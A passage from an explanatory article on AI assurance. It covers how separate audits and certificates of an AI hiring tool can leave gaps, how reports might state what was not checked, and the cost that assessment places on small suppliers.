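| Security certificate for the cloud host | The host protects its computers and data | Secure computers can produce unfair rankings |
| Bias audit of the tool | Men and women did equally well in certain office jobs | The auditor did not compare applicants by career history |

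All four could be accurate, yet together they might make the supermarket overconfident. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk and protect AI companies more than people. It says, for example, that the scope of New York's hiring law is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company facing a lawsuit could also point to its certificates as proof that it had been careful.

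Reports would be harder to misread if they stated prominently what the assurer had not checked, including versions, uses and groups of people. Someone also has to notice when several reports omit the same thing. Partnership on AI wants policymakers to bring together companies, researchers and civil society to agree on which kinds of assurer should check which qualities, and at which level of the supply chain. For the hiring tool, such an agreement might assign the model's general behaviour to the developer's assurer and the rankings to the integrator's. The supermarket would then know that it had to arrange a test of the tool on its own applicants.

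Combining methods can also narrow the gaps. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service pairs an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, which suits products that change often.

### The cost to small firms

A thorough assessment takes about as much work for a small supplier as for a large one. If it costs £50,000, a model developer with 2,000 business customers spends £25 per customer, while an integrator with ten customers spends £5,000. The integrator may have to raise its prices or do without a certificate, and buyers who insist on one will turn to larger suppliers. Repeating the assessment after every significant change multiplies the difference.

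Desai argues that requirements should match the risk and remain practical for smaller developers. A small company whose tool sorts its customers' invoices might then need only a short review. But size alone would be a poor reason to exempt a hiring tool, because rejected applicants lose just as much when the vendor is small.

Public money could reduce the cost where the risk justifies a full assessment. Partnership on AI recommends that governments review how their purchasing and funding rules support assurance. A health service or a group of local councils could pay for one assessment of a product that many of them use, and require the supplier to let them all read the report. Each buyer would still have to test the product on its own cases, but a small council could spend its limited budget on that test instead of repeating the assessment.
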